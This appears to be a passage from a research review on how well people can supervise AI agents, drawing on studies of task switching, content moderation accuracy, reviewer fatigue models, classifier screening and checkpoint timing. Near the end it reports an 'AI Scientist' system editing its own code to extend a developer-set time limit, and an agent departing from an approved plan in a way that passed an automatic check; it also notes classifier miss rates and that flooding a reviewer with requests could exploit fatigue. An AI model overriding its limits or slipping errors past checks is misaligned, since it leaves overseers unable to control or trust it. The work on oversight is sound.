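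Waiting is also why many programmers run several agents. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 14 experienced users at a research organisation, eight of whom usually had three coding sessions open at once. Interviewees sometimes missed that an agent had stopped or needed an answer, forgot which session was working on which feature, and struggled to resume work after interruptions. One, who ran five or six agents, described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

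Psychologists call a related problem a **switch cost**. People are slower and less accurate when they switch tasks than when they repeat one. One theory is that the mind needs time to prepare for the new task. Another is that the old task is still active and interferes with the new one. Both are plausible for someone who turns from one agent's database query to another agent's email.

In 2023 experiments, Hirsch and colleagues found that the last step before an interruption stays active in memory, and that people did better when the first step afterward was of the same kind. Reviewers might find it easier to resume by repeating their last check before starting a new one, which would also guard against some skipped checks. Nobody in these experiments used that strategy, so these benefits are only a reasonable guess.

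Switch costs measured in the laboratory are weak evidence about office work, because the laboratory tasks take a second or two, follow a few simple rules, and show everything needed for an answer on the screen. In Hirsch's 2025 experiment, coming back from an interruption slowed people by about half a second. At that rate, a reviewer would need to switch about 6,600 times to lose an hour.

If switching between agents wastes much more time than that, the extra time must go into work that the experiments leave out, such as rereading the code and remembering what the agent was supposed to do. People at work can also choose when to switch and leave themselves notes. The experiments show that switching wastes time, but they can't be used to estimate how much time someone supervising agents loses.

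### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers who study people controlling several robots use a simple formula for how many one person can handle, which they call fan-out:

agents per person = (unattended time / attention time) + 1

Unattended time is how long an agent can work before it needs the person, and attention time is how long the person then spends on it. If each agent works for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of review, one person can oversee five agents, because they can review the other four while the first one works.

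This assumes that the person can start reviewing immediately. If they need a minute to remember what each agent was doing, attention time rises from three minutes to four:

12 / (3 + 1) + 1 = 4

One minute of resumption time therefore reduces the number of agents from five to four, and two minutes would reduce it to 3.4. The formula gives a higher number when agents work unattended for longer between reviews, but the person may also forget more in that time, which would cancel out some of the gain.

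The formula gives an upper limit, since it leaves the person no time for breaks or their own work. It also assumes that agents finish at regular intervals, but in practice sometimes two may need attention at once and at other times none does. If working and review times vary randomly around the averages above (following an exponential distribution), a person with four agents is busy 79% of the time, yet each agent waits about four minutes on average before its review begins. People who try to clear that queue may rush their reviews.

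Waiting matters less if an agent has something else to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person, who is only sometimes available. An agent can submit a question and continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer. It can also search existing records and withdraw the question if it finds the answer there. An agent can often keep working while it waits to learn which currency a report should use, but it has to wait for approval before deleting a database.

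The formula's main weakness is that it leaves out accuracy. In Dissanayake's experiment, a task took about 11 minutes, including repairs, when participants caught the silent fault and about six when they missed it. If agents work for 30 minutes and resumption time is one minute, the formula implies that a person who catches the fault can supervise about three agents and a person who misses it about five. A company that judged reviewers by how many agents they ran could therefore reward those who missed more faults.

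Long and colleagues tested a dashboard that helps people plan parallel work, see which agent needs attention and catch up on what it has done. Sixteen developers completed short coding tasks 63% faster with the dashboard, and the most agents they supervised at once rose by one on average. They also reported that keeping track of the agents took less effort.

But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent. Better summaries can shorten the resumption lag without making it easier to judge whether the code is right. To find the number of agents a person can supervise safely, researchers would have to plant the same faults in the agents' work, vary the number of agents, and measure catch rates and false alarms.

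### The "brain fry" survey

A Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 full-time workers at large American companies is often cited as evidence that people can't handle many AI tools at once (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026, *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*). Workers who used up to three AI tools reported higher productivity, but those who used four or more reported much lower productivity, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *'AI brain fry' is real*.

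Workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. The survey also asked whether people had ever felt mentally tired from using or overseeing AI tools more than their minds could cope with, a question quoted in Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*. Of the workers who used AI, 14% said yes. The researchers call this tiredness "brain fry".

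People who said yes also reported 11% more minor errors and 39% more major ones, according to UNLEASH's *Your employees have AI brain fry & it's affecting your business*. About 34% of them intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of the others.

These are correlations between people's own reports, so it is hard to tell what caused what. Someone with too much work may use more AI tools, feel more tired and make more mistakes, even if the tools do no harm. Tired people may also remember their mistakes better. Answering yes to the question also meant agreeing that AI caused the fatigue.

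The survey is even weaker evidence about how many agents a person can review. The Decoder describes three simultaneous AI tools as "the limit", but a person can use four tools on different days or run ten agents inside one tool. Oversight also had a broad meaning in the survey. Rogelberg gives reading and interpreting a language model's text as an example of high oversight, and an agent doing administrative tasks as an example of low oversight.

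Axios reports that people who used multiple tools or oversaw multiple agents were most at risk of "brain fry". This fits Long's developers' reports of missed requests and lost context. Employers therefore have a reason to ask reviewers how they are coping, but a reviewer who feels fine may still be missing faults, as many confident participants did in Dissanayake's experiment.

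## Evidence from content moderation

Content moderators decide whether posts, images and videos break a platform's rules, sometimes thousands of times a day. Their work seems relevant to people who approve agents' actions, but platforms publish very little about how often their human moderators are wrong, and nobody appears to have published a study of how a moderator's accuracy changes over a shift. There is much more evidence that the job harms moderators' mental health, but this doesn't show that they make more mistakes.

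### How posts reach a moderator

A post usually enters the moderation system when a user reports it or software flags it. According to Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018), the company sent each report to a team that knew the language or the type of violation. Each moderator worked through a queue and could pass difficult cases to specialists.

Two years later, software was ranking the queue by urgency rather than by order of arrival. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) lists the main factors as the harm a post could do, how fast it was spreading and how likely it was to break the rules. If the software was nearly certain about a post, it could remove the post without human review. People reviewed the posts it was less certain about. Facebook's owner, Meta, says their decisions also serve as training data for the software.

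Moderators apply a written rulebook. Meta gives its reviewers a searchable copy, regular coaching, and a tool that highlights slurs and the names of dangerous organisations.

Reddit relies on volunteers instead. They can sort and filter the queue of reported posts, or ignore it and moderate posts wherever they find them. *Modeling the Modqueue* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2024) cites an estimate that these volunteers together worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020.

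Reliable current figures for moderators' quotas, accuracy targets and time limits per decision are hard to find. This is a serious gap, because a moderator with a quota can't slow down for a difficult post without rushing others.

### What published accuracy figures measure

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation systems, according to the European Commission. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the reports of the eight largest social media platforms for the second half of 2025, the first to use a common format. The accuracy figures they compared describe software, so they don't give an error rate for people:

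| Platform | Accuracy | Precision (share of removals that were correct) | Recall (catch rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's software can miss nearly half of all violations and still be "100% accurate" because violations are rare. If 1,000 posts in a million broke the rules, software with Facebook's error rates would remove 520 of them, along with about 22 harmless posts, and miss the other 480. That is about 502 mistakes in a million decisions, or 99.95% accuracy, which rounds to 100%. Software that never removed anything would be 99.9% accurate.

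The platforms may also have calculated these figures in different ways. YouTube's catch rate is so low that it probably doesn't mean what it seems to. TikTok's recall of 93.8% is the same as the share of violating content that its software handled without human review in late 2025, as reported by Social Media Today. If the two are the same measurement, TikTok's "recall" may leave out violations that neither software nor people found.

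Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for its "moderation systems" in the first half of 2025. The figure for its automated systems in the second half was 91.8%, but the new reporting format took effect between the two, so the drop probably comes from a different calculation rather than worse moderation.

Meta publishes a broader figure that includes people's decisions. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) states that about 91% of enforcement actions on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of the first half of 2026. Meta also estimates the number of wrongful removals, but its *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that this total combines mistakes by software and by human reviewers. Neither figure shows how often human reviewers were wrong.

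The error rate depends heavily on the denominator here too. Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). This is compatible with 9% of removals being wrong, because Meta removed less than 1% of all content that quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), and 9% of 1% is 0.09%.

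### Why a quality score measures agreement

Meta estimates how many removals were correct by having people review a sample of them again. Meta's *Precision* (2025) acknowledges that these reviewers make mistakes too. Sometimes two of them judge the same post, and a third settles any disagreement.

A quality audit of an individual moderator uses the same idea. An auditor decides some of the moderator's cases again, and the score is the share on which they agree. Suppose the moderator judges 90 of 100 posts correctly and the auditor judges 95 correctly. If they make mistakes independently, they will agree on about 86 posts. If the moderator also made all five of the auditor's mistakes, they will agree on 95. The moderator's score could therefore be 86% or 95% with no difference in accuracy.

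A moderator and an auditor are likely to make the same mistake when both have learned the same misreading of a rule. A moderator who wants a high score also has a reason to predict the auditor's decision, which isn't always the correct one.

Meta's own figures suggest that measurements of content can depend heavily on how reviewers judge it. Between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers worked, which affected how they labelled the samples.

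People also disagree with their own earlier decisions. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an analysis by Gordon and colleagues of software that detects toxic comments. The software scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but its score fell to 0.73 after Gordon and colleagues adjusted for how inconsistently individuals had labelled the comments. A moderator's score could fall in the same way if the auditor would have decided differently on another day.

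An audit can still be useful, especially if the auditor doesn't know what the moderator decided. But it needs to include posts the moderator left up as well as those they removed, because a sample of only removed posts can't include violations the moderator missed.

### Why appeals don't give an error rate

Users can appeal against a platform's decision, first to the platform and then to an independent body. In February 2026, the European Commission reported that platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users had appealed internally since the Digital Services Act took effect. This doesn't mean that 30% of all decisions were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case.

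Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 2% of the removals are mistakes. If users appeal half of the 20,000 mistakes and 1% of the 980,000 correct removals, the platform will receive 19,800 appeals. It should reverse 10,000 of them, or about half, even though its error rate is only 2%. The other 10,000 mistakes never appear in the appeal figures.

How often independent bodies disagree with platforms depends strongly on which cases they receive. Between April 2025 and March 2026, one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, disagreed with platforms in 59% of the 2,907 cases where it could examine the content, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). About half of the cases were complaints that a platform had left up hate speech, and the centre sided with the user in 70% of those. Without them, the disagreement rate would be 48%.

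In another 7,378 cases, the platform didn't supply the content, so the centre decided for the user by default. Counting those as reversals would raise the rate from 59% to 88%. At another body, User Rights, the rate was 84.4%, according to the DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. None of these rates separates decisions by people from decisions by software.

### Accuracy over a spell of moderation

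The closest evidence comes from paid online workers doing related tasks. In *Social Turing Tests* (2012), experts and online workers tried to pick out fake social media profiles, and the researchers compared average speed and accuracy at each position in the sequence. Both groups got faster on average as they went on. The experts' accuracy held steady, but the online workers' accuracy tended to fall.

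This resembles the mammogram studies, in which experts worked faster and found as many cancers, or almost as many. But a decline over a short series of profiles is weak evidence about the seventh hour of a shift, and fake profiles are neither distressing nor governed by a long rulebook. The online workers may also have cared less than the experts about answering correctly.

In contrast, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that the quality of online workers' work stayed consistent throughout their time on a task. They could take a break or switch tasks whenever they liked, so tired workers could stop before their work got worse. A moderator with a fixed shift and a queue to clear has less freedom to stop.

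Neither study measured moderators at work, and no published study seems to compare moderators' accuracy by hour of shift, queue size or number of switches between policies. Radiologists make more errors late in long shifts, so moderators might too, but that is an inference from a different job.

Platforms could probably measure how moderators' accuracy changes over a shift with data they already have. Meta relabels samples of removed posts, and its systems presumably record who made each decision and when. If it also relabeled a sample of posts that moderators left up, it could estimate catch rates and false alarms for each hour of a shift. It would have to account for the order of the queue, because if urgent posts come first, moderators may see different kinds of posts early and late in a shift.

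### What the job does to moderators

*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. They spent an average of three hours a day sorting potentially distressing material, and two thirds had handled material showing physical or sexual abuse of children. In questionnaires, 26% scored above the cutoff for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), 48% for depression and 69% for physical symptoms such as headaches and stomach problems.

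The paper also gives a PTSD figure of 48%, but this covers only the 90 people who reported a traumatic experience of the kind a diagnosis requires. The survey had no comparison group, and people with symptoms may have been either more or less willing than others to take part.

A second study compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people who labelled data or provided technical support. This time, trained interviewers also assessed everyone. Moderators had more severe PTSD symptoms and were about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder. Five of the 19 moderators scored above the questionnaire's cutoff for PTSD, but the interviewers diagnosed it in only one. The questionnaire percentages are therefore better evidence of widespread symptoms than of how many moderators have PTSD.

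More hours of exposure to distressing material didn't clearly predict worse symptoms among the contractors. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that working conditions and individual responses matter in addition to the amount of exposure. The evidence that exposure matters less than expected is weak, though, because the same analysis adjusted for how upsetting moderators found their intrusive memories. If exposure causes upsetting memories that in turn cause PTSD, adjusting for the memories hides part of the effect of exposure. Two surveys by Spence and colleagues, which Gauthier and colleagues also describe, did find more distress among people with more exposure.

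Gauthier and colleagues measured moderators' health and working conditions rather than their accuracy, so none of this shows whether distressed moderators make more mistakes. Distress could plausibly lower accuracy by making moderators rush or look away. It could also make them delete more posts, so they would catch more violations but also wrongly remove more acceptable posts.

### Breaks with pictures of baby animals

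The experiment in *Awe Versus Aww* (Cook, Cai and Wohn, 2022) does not clearly connect stress with accuracy, although its participants had to judge hundreds of posts. It recruited 387 people, nearly all of whom had worked or volunteered as moderators. The paper's summary gives the number of posts as 200, but its description of the method gives 400. Participants could take a 30-second break after every 20 posts. During the breaks, some saw only the words "Take a break!", while others also saw baby animals or beautiful landscapes.

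The researchers measured stress, fatigue and emotional distress after the task, but did not report whether participants judged the posts correctly. The study therefore can't show whether breaks, pictures or stress affected accuracy.

The pictures didn't help people feel better either. Among people with more than two years' experience, those who saw pictures reported more fatigue and distress than those who saw only the words. Cook and colleagues suggest that doing nothing during a break may be best. But because of an error in the survey's initial design, participants chose one of three links instead of being assigned at random. The groups may therefore have differed from the start, and nobody measured how participants felt beforehand.

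All three groups had breaks, so the experiment can't show whether a 30-second break is better than none. Cook and colleagues recommend 7.5 minutes of rest after every 50 minutes, but they take this from earlier research on computer work, not from their own results.

### Hiding the worst words

Park and colleagues measured how accurately 80 people, 11 of whom had been moderators, decided whether to delete or keep 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful. One group saw the original comments with important words highlighted. For the other groups, the researchers hid the target of the hatred, softened the offensive words, or did both and let people click to see the original.

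Because half the comments were hateful, the published accuracy and catch rates also reveal roughly how many harmless comments each group deleted:

| What participants saw | Hateful comments deleted | Harmless comments deleted | Time for 100 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 62% | 4% | 18 minutes |
| Target hidden | 54% | 4% | 18 minutes |
| Offensive words softened | 67% | 7% | 26 minutes |
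| Both changes, with originals a click away | 71% | 13% | 25 minutes |

The differences in accuracy and catch rate could be due to chance. If the higher catch rate in the last row is real, it probably came from a greater willingness to delete comments, which a lower criterion (c) indicates. From the first row to the last, c falls from about 0.7 to 0.3, and d′, which measures the ability to tell hateful comments from harmless ones, falls from about 2.1 to 1.7.

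Individuals differed from one another far more than the groups did. Among the 20 people who saw the original comments, one deleted 5% of the hateful ones and another deleted 98%. Participants had only a brief definition of hate speech to follow, so a detailed rulebook and training should narrow that range, though the experiment can't show by how much.

All four groups felt worse and more tired afterwards. On a scale of emotions from −24 to +24, the average for people who saw the original comments fell from 12 to about 2 in less than 20 minutes of moderation. Changing the comments didn't reduce this effect, but people who saw the changed versions rated them less hateful. Three quarters of those who saw softened words also felt the softening had protected them. No group read only harmless comments, so it isn't clear how much of the fatigue came from reading hateful comments and how much from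 making 100 decisions.

Park and colleagues measured both fatigue and accuracy, but they compared groups and didn't test whether the people who became most tired made the most mistakes. Their accuracy figures also cover the whole task, so they wouldn't show a decline during it. No published study appears to have established a link between harm to moderators and loss of accuracy.

Several people who saw the original comments worried that reading so much hatred was making it seem normal. One began to wonder whether the baseball players whom commenters attacked had really done something wrong. If a moderator's idea of what is acceptable shifts in this way, they could start to miss hate speech without feeling tired, so there is some reason to look for this effect.

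Platforms can protect moderators before there is proof that doing so improves their work. Meta's *Helping reviewers make the right calls* describes tools that let reviewers mute videos, blur images or view them in black and white. Park and colleagues cite experiments in which blurring and removing colour made people feel better without making them less accurate. But softening the words in comments made people about 44% slower, and a moderator with a quota might avoid a tool that caused such a delay.

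### Queue order and the move to automation

Reviewing urgent posts first should reduce harm, but people may never review the posts at the bottom of the queue. One example comes from a decision in CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation. Meta had removed a news outlet's post and sent it to a channel where people check for mistaken removals. Nobody checked it, partly "due to the capacity allocated to the market" and partly because other posts had higher priority scores. The mistake would have gone uncorrected even if moderators had judged every post they saw correctly.

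Researchers know little about which queue design helps people judge accurately. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan used a simulation because observing Reddit's volunteers would have required intrusive tracking software. They measured efficiency, workload and wellbeing, but left accuracy for later work.

Software is taking over more of the decisions. TikTok had 6,354 moderators covering the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in the first half of 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). Meta began deploying more advanced AI systems for enforcement in early 2026. It credits large language models with helping to reduce the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026.

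It is hard to tell how much moderation people still do. Park and colleagues cite a 2024 report in which X, formerly Twitter, attributed 99.75% of its hate speech removals to human moderators. Trujillo and colleagues found that X also labelled almost every decision in the EU's database of moderation decisions as manual. They consider this implausible because X usually acted on the same day the post appeared. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their own reports but labelled no decisions in the database as fully automated.

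People still seem to handle the cases that software can't settle, such as comments that repeat a slur to criticise it, which software can easily misclassify as hate speech. People also review some priority reports. Snapchat, for example, uses no automation to handle notices from "trusted flaggers", which are organisations officially recognised for their expertise in illegal content.

When software takes over the easy posts, human accuracy becomes harder to track over time. Suppose moderators are right about 99% of 900 easy posts and 70% of 100 difficult ones, which is 96% overall. Once they review only the difficult posts, their accuracy drops to 70%, even though no one has become worse at the job. A company that compared the two figures might blame fatigue for a drop caused by the change in the work.

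### How far the evidence applies to agents

Moderators probably see bad items much more often than people who approve every action an agent takes. Violations are rare across a whole platform, but reports and ranking fill the moderation queue with suspicious posts. Approval requests for coding agents are mostly routine commands. People miss more of what they rarely see, and this low-prevalence effect should be stronger for agent reviewers. Park's participants missed 38% of hateful comments shown in their original form, but rarity can't explain that result because half the comments were hateful.

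An agent's log is also rarely upsetting, so the findings about trauma apply to few agent reviewers, perhaps those whose agents handle abusive material. Fatigue from making many decisions could affect people in both jobs, but the moderation studies don't separate it from distress.

Content moderators and agent reviewers need different kinds of context. A moderator applies one rulebook to everyone and can often judge a post from its content, but may need background knowledge to recognise sarcasm or understand a reference to local politics. An agent reviewer has to know what the user authorised and what the agent did earlier. Auditors of agent reviews would need the same information. Without it, they might disagree with a reviewer only because they had seen less.

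The largest difference between content moderation and agent oversight may be how easily people can undo a mistake. A platform can restore a post it wrongly removed, though this can be slow. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide a case. A platform can also take down a harmful post that a moderator wrongly left up, although people will have seen it by then. Wrongly refusing an agent's action usually delays the work by a few minutes, while wrongly approving one can destroy data permanently. A moderator who deletes only the clearest violations may be striking a reasonable balance between harm and free speech, but objecting only in the clearest cases would be a poor habit for someone who approves changes to a production database.

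## Deciding which actions reach a human, and arranging the review

Reviewers may stop more dangerous actions if they see fewer requests. This happens only if their attention declines quickly and an automated check picks out the risky actions fairly well. Simulations show how this could work, but nobody has reliably measured how quickly attention declines in people who review agents.

Automated screening is the best-tested way to reduce the number of requests. The evidence for most other parts of a review process comes from hospitals and laboratories, and some parts have no supporting evidence.

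### A reviewer with limited capacity

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests accumulate:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action, ℓ is the number of requests they have reviewed, and C is their capacity. The reviewer stops every dangerous action up to request C. Each request after that lowers r by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

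Suppose a reviewer's capacity is 25 and an agent takes 100 actions, one of which is dangerous and equally likely to come at any point. If the reviewer sees all 100, they are certain to catch the dangerous action if it is among the first 25. Their chance of catching it averages 59% if it is among the next 40 and is 20% if it is among the last 35. Overall, they catch it about 56% of the time.

Now suppose an automated check sends the reviewer only the riskiest 50 actions, and these include the dangerous one 90% of the time. The reviewer's reliability averages 87% over 50 requests, so they catch the dangerous action about 78% of the time (0.9 × 0.87), which is more often than they would without the check.

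Using the automated check is better than sending everything only if the 50 actions it sends include the dangerous one more than 64% of the time. Choosing 50 at random would lower the catch rate to about 44%.

The result also depends on the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than measured. The table shows the catch rate for slower declines:

| Reliability after the first 25 requests | All 100 actions sent | Riskiest 50 sent |
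|---|---|---|
| Falls by 2 points per request, as Turan assumes | 56% | 78% |
| Falls by 0.5 points per request | 86% | 87% |
| Doesn't fall | 100% | 90% |

If a reviewer's reliability doesn't fall as requests increase, sending fewer actions can only lower the chance of catching the dangerous one, even if the reviewer is mediocre. Someone who always catches half of the dangerous actions they see would catch it 50% of the time when sent all 100 requests, but 45% of the time when sent only the riskiest 50, which include it 90% of the time.

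The order of requests matters as well as their number, because in the model each request affects only later ones. If the team put the riskiest 50 first and the other 50 after them, the reviewer would catch the dangerous action 81% of the time, slightly more often than if they never saw the second 50. A team can sort a queue of audits this way, but approval requests usually arrive in the order the agent works. Adding people would help more, since two reviewers with 50 requests each would catch the dangerous action 87% of the time, and nobody would have to guess which actions were risky.

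Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, after labelling 83 of them as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. When the reviewer's capacity was 25, the best policy sent 80 actions (64%) to the reviewer and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% when every action was sent. The best policy went far over capacity because even a worn-out reviewer in this model stops one dangerous action in five.

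Dangerous actions make up a much smaller share of what real agents do, and Turan deliberately chose hard cases. The model also leaves out false alarms and assumes that a fresh reviewer never misses anything, but fresh participants in recent experiments caught about half of the faults. Deciding which actions are risky is also difficult. When Turan had a language model label the actions as three different reviewers, the "cautious" one called 45 of them safe and the "pragmatic" one called 87 safe.

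Anyone who can increase the number of requests could exploit a reviewer's declining attention, so limiting the volume is also a security measure.

### Taking the reviewer's workload into account

A system could also change what it sends as the reviewer gets tired. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a method that decides whether an AI or a human expert should label each image in a series. Only the images the expert labels add to their workload. The method learns by trial and error to get as many labels right as possible while keeping the expert's share of the work within set limits. It might send a hard image to the expert early in a session but leave an equally hard one to the AI later.

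FALCON was tested with simulated experts. In one version, their accuracy started at 90%, rose to 100% as they warmed up, then fell towards 70% and didn't recover until the next session. On sets of photographs and medical images, FALCON was more accurate than methods that don't account for fatigue, including when the simulated experts' fatigue followed an unfamiliar pattern.

But Zhang and colleagues assumed the same kind of fatigue curve in both their method and their simulated experts. The simulated experts were also as likely to mislabel an easy image as a hard one. The experiments therefore show that a system can take advantage of predictable fatigue, but not that real reviewers tire predictably.

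The warm-up is a realistic addition, since people in Dissanayake's and Wauters's studies also did better once they got started. It may therefore be better not to start a reviewer's day with the most dangerous decision.

### Automatic screening

With automatic screening, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. In Claude Code, the agent then usually looks for a safer way to continue, so most blocked actions never reach a person. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

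In the study with paid testers, the classifier did far better than people. Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety system had already flagged them for review, and they all came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model then graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with screening. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a production database.

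These rates cover only flagged sessions, so the comparison could mislead if the safety system flags one kind of session more often than the other. Suppose each kind produces six seriously harmful sessions in every 10,000. If the system flags 95 of the manual sessions and 250 of the screened ones, perhaps because blocked commands trigger flags, the rates will be 6.3% and 2.4% even though screening prevented no harm. The figures could also understate the benefit of screening if screened sessions run longer and give the agent more chances to do harm.

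Screening was optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have differed from those who didn't. "Manual approval" also doesn't mean a person saw the harmful action, because many users had standing permissions. Anthropic didn't publish the number of sessions, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. The comparison supports the experiment with testers but is weaker evidence on its own.

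The classifier still misses some dangerous actions. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the classifier in response, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, so the 7% isn't an estimate of how often it misses dangerous actions in ordinary work.

Screening also changes the mix of actions that a person sees. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 actions are dangerous, and a classifier catches 83% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of safe ones, as Anthropic's did in an earlier test. It would block about eight dangerous actions and four safe ones. If a person reviewed those 12, two thirds would be dangerous, compared with 1% of all the agent's actions, so the rarity of dangerous actions would no longer make the reviewer reluctant to object.

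The reviewer could then help by releasing the four safe actions, but might also release a dangerous one. The other two dangerous actions would run without anyone seeing them. A random audit of 50 actions the classifier had allowed would include one of those two only about a tenth of the time, so audits should concentrate on the actions that could do the most harm.

A more sensitive classifier isn't necessarily better if a person has to check everything it flags. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier, used alone, would flag about nine of the ten dangerous actions, along with 84 safe ones. In Turan's model, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would stop about five dangerous actions when given that list, but could stop eight when given a list of 12 requests. A reviewer who never tired would stop more with the longer list.

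Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, and some of the customers Vorwerck interviewed do. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks every call by hand when an agent works on production systems. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reads the agent's comments on a colleague's code before they go out. The vendor chose to feature these customers, so their practice isn't evidence that manual review works.

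The company's advice is reasonable even though its testers approved 86% of dangerous commands, because high-stakes changes are few and the engineer may know something the classifier doesn't, such as which database a customer is using that day. The safest arrangement is for both to check. If the classifier catches 83% of dangerous changes and the engineer catches 50%, together they will catch about 92%, provided they don't tend to miss the same ones.

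### Other ways to reduce requests

Each way of reducing requests leaves a different decision to the person:

| Method | What a person still decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic screening | What to do when the agent can't work around a block | Nobody sees the dangerous actions that the classifier allows |
| Standing permissions | Anything outside the rules | One broad rule can allow almost anything |
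| Sandbox | What may leave the sandbox | Useful work eventually has to leave |
| Approval of plans | Whether the approach is right | The agent may not follow the plan |
| Timed checkpoints | Whether the work so far is right | The agent may do something irreversible between checkpoints |

Standing permissions are the riskiest of these when they are broad. Claude Code's auto mode now ignores any permission that would let an agent run arbitrary code. Standing refusals are safer because a team that forgets an old one may delay some work, rather than lose data as it might with an old permission. Engineers at Nuro use standing refusals to forbid commands such as recursive deletes.

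A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can't reach real files or accounts. Nobody needs to approve actions whose effects stay inside the sandbox, as long as the agent can't change the sandbox's limits. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a cautionary example involving Sakana AI's "AI Scientist", a system that runs experiments automatically. When experiments exceeded the time limit set by its developers, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

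Approving a plan doesn't ensure that the agent carries it out. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check. Someone who had approved the right plan and checked the final number would have missed the error.

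### Timing checkpoints by their cost

A person can also check an agent's work at a few points along the way. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) developed a way to choose those points. They first watched eight people deal with agents' mistakes. The participants usually looked at the final result, searched the record from the beginning for the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it repeated the steps from there.

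Frequent checks take time, but infrequent checks leave more work to search and redo after an error. For each possible next checkpoint, the method adds the time to check the work to the expected time to find an error and redo the steps after it. It works backwards from the end of the task to pick the checkpoints with the lowest expected total.

Unreliable steps need more checks. In one five-step example, the agent gets each of the first two steps right 70% of the time and the later ones 85% or 90% of the time. A user who has confirmed the first step should check again after the second, third and fifth.

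Zhou and colleagues tested the method with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that were shopping online, editing images or playing a cooking game. Participants took 229 seconds per task with the timed checkpoints, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. Each check also took 38% less time, and 39 of the 48 preferred the timed checkpoints.

The benefit depended on where the error was:

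| Position of the error | Change in total time with timed checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Early | About 29% less |
| Middle | About 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

How much time a check partway through a task saves depends on where the error is. In the shopping task, the agent took 20 seconds to repeat each of the eight steps. If someone finds an error in the first step only at the end, repeating everything takes the agent 160 seconds. A check after the fourth step would cut that to 80 seconds. If the error is in the last step, the agent repeats only that step either way, so the earlier check saves no time.

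The experiment measured time rather than catch rates, so it doesn't show that checkpoints help people notice more errors. Six of each participant's seven tasks contained an error, which is very unlike ordinary work. The experiment also compared checkpoints only with a single check at the end, so it doesn't show how they compare with approving every action.

Waiting for the agent made up 78% of the total time. Someone who does other work while they wait would save less of their own time, and would have to find their place again after every check. If the time for each check included that resumption lag, the method would yield fewer checks.

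A person should review an irreversible action before the agent takes it, because redoing the work cannot undo it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include compulsory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

### How agent design can undermine oversight

Passi and Singh argue that a person overseeing an agent needs to know its abilities and limits, see what it is doing, have control over how it works, and be able to intervene in time. In the products they observed, builders had concentrated on intervention and, to some extent, control. A stop button is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work, but without that account a person may not know when to press it.

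A complete record may be too long to help a reviewer. In one study, five cooperating agents had to find which two birthplaces of American presidents were farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

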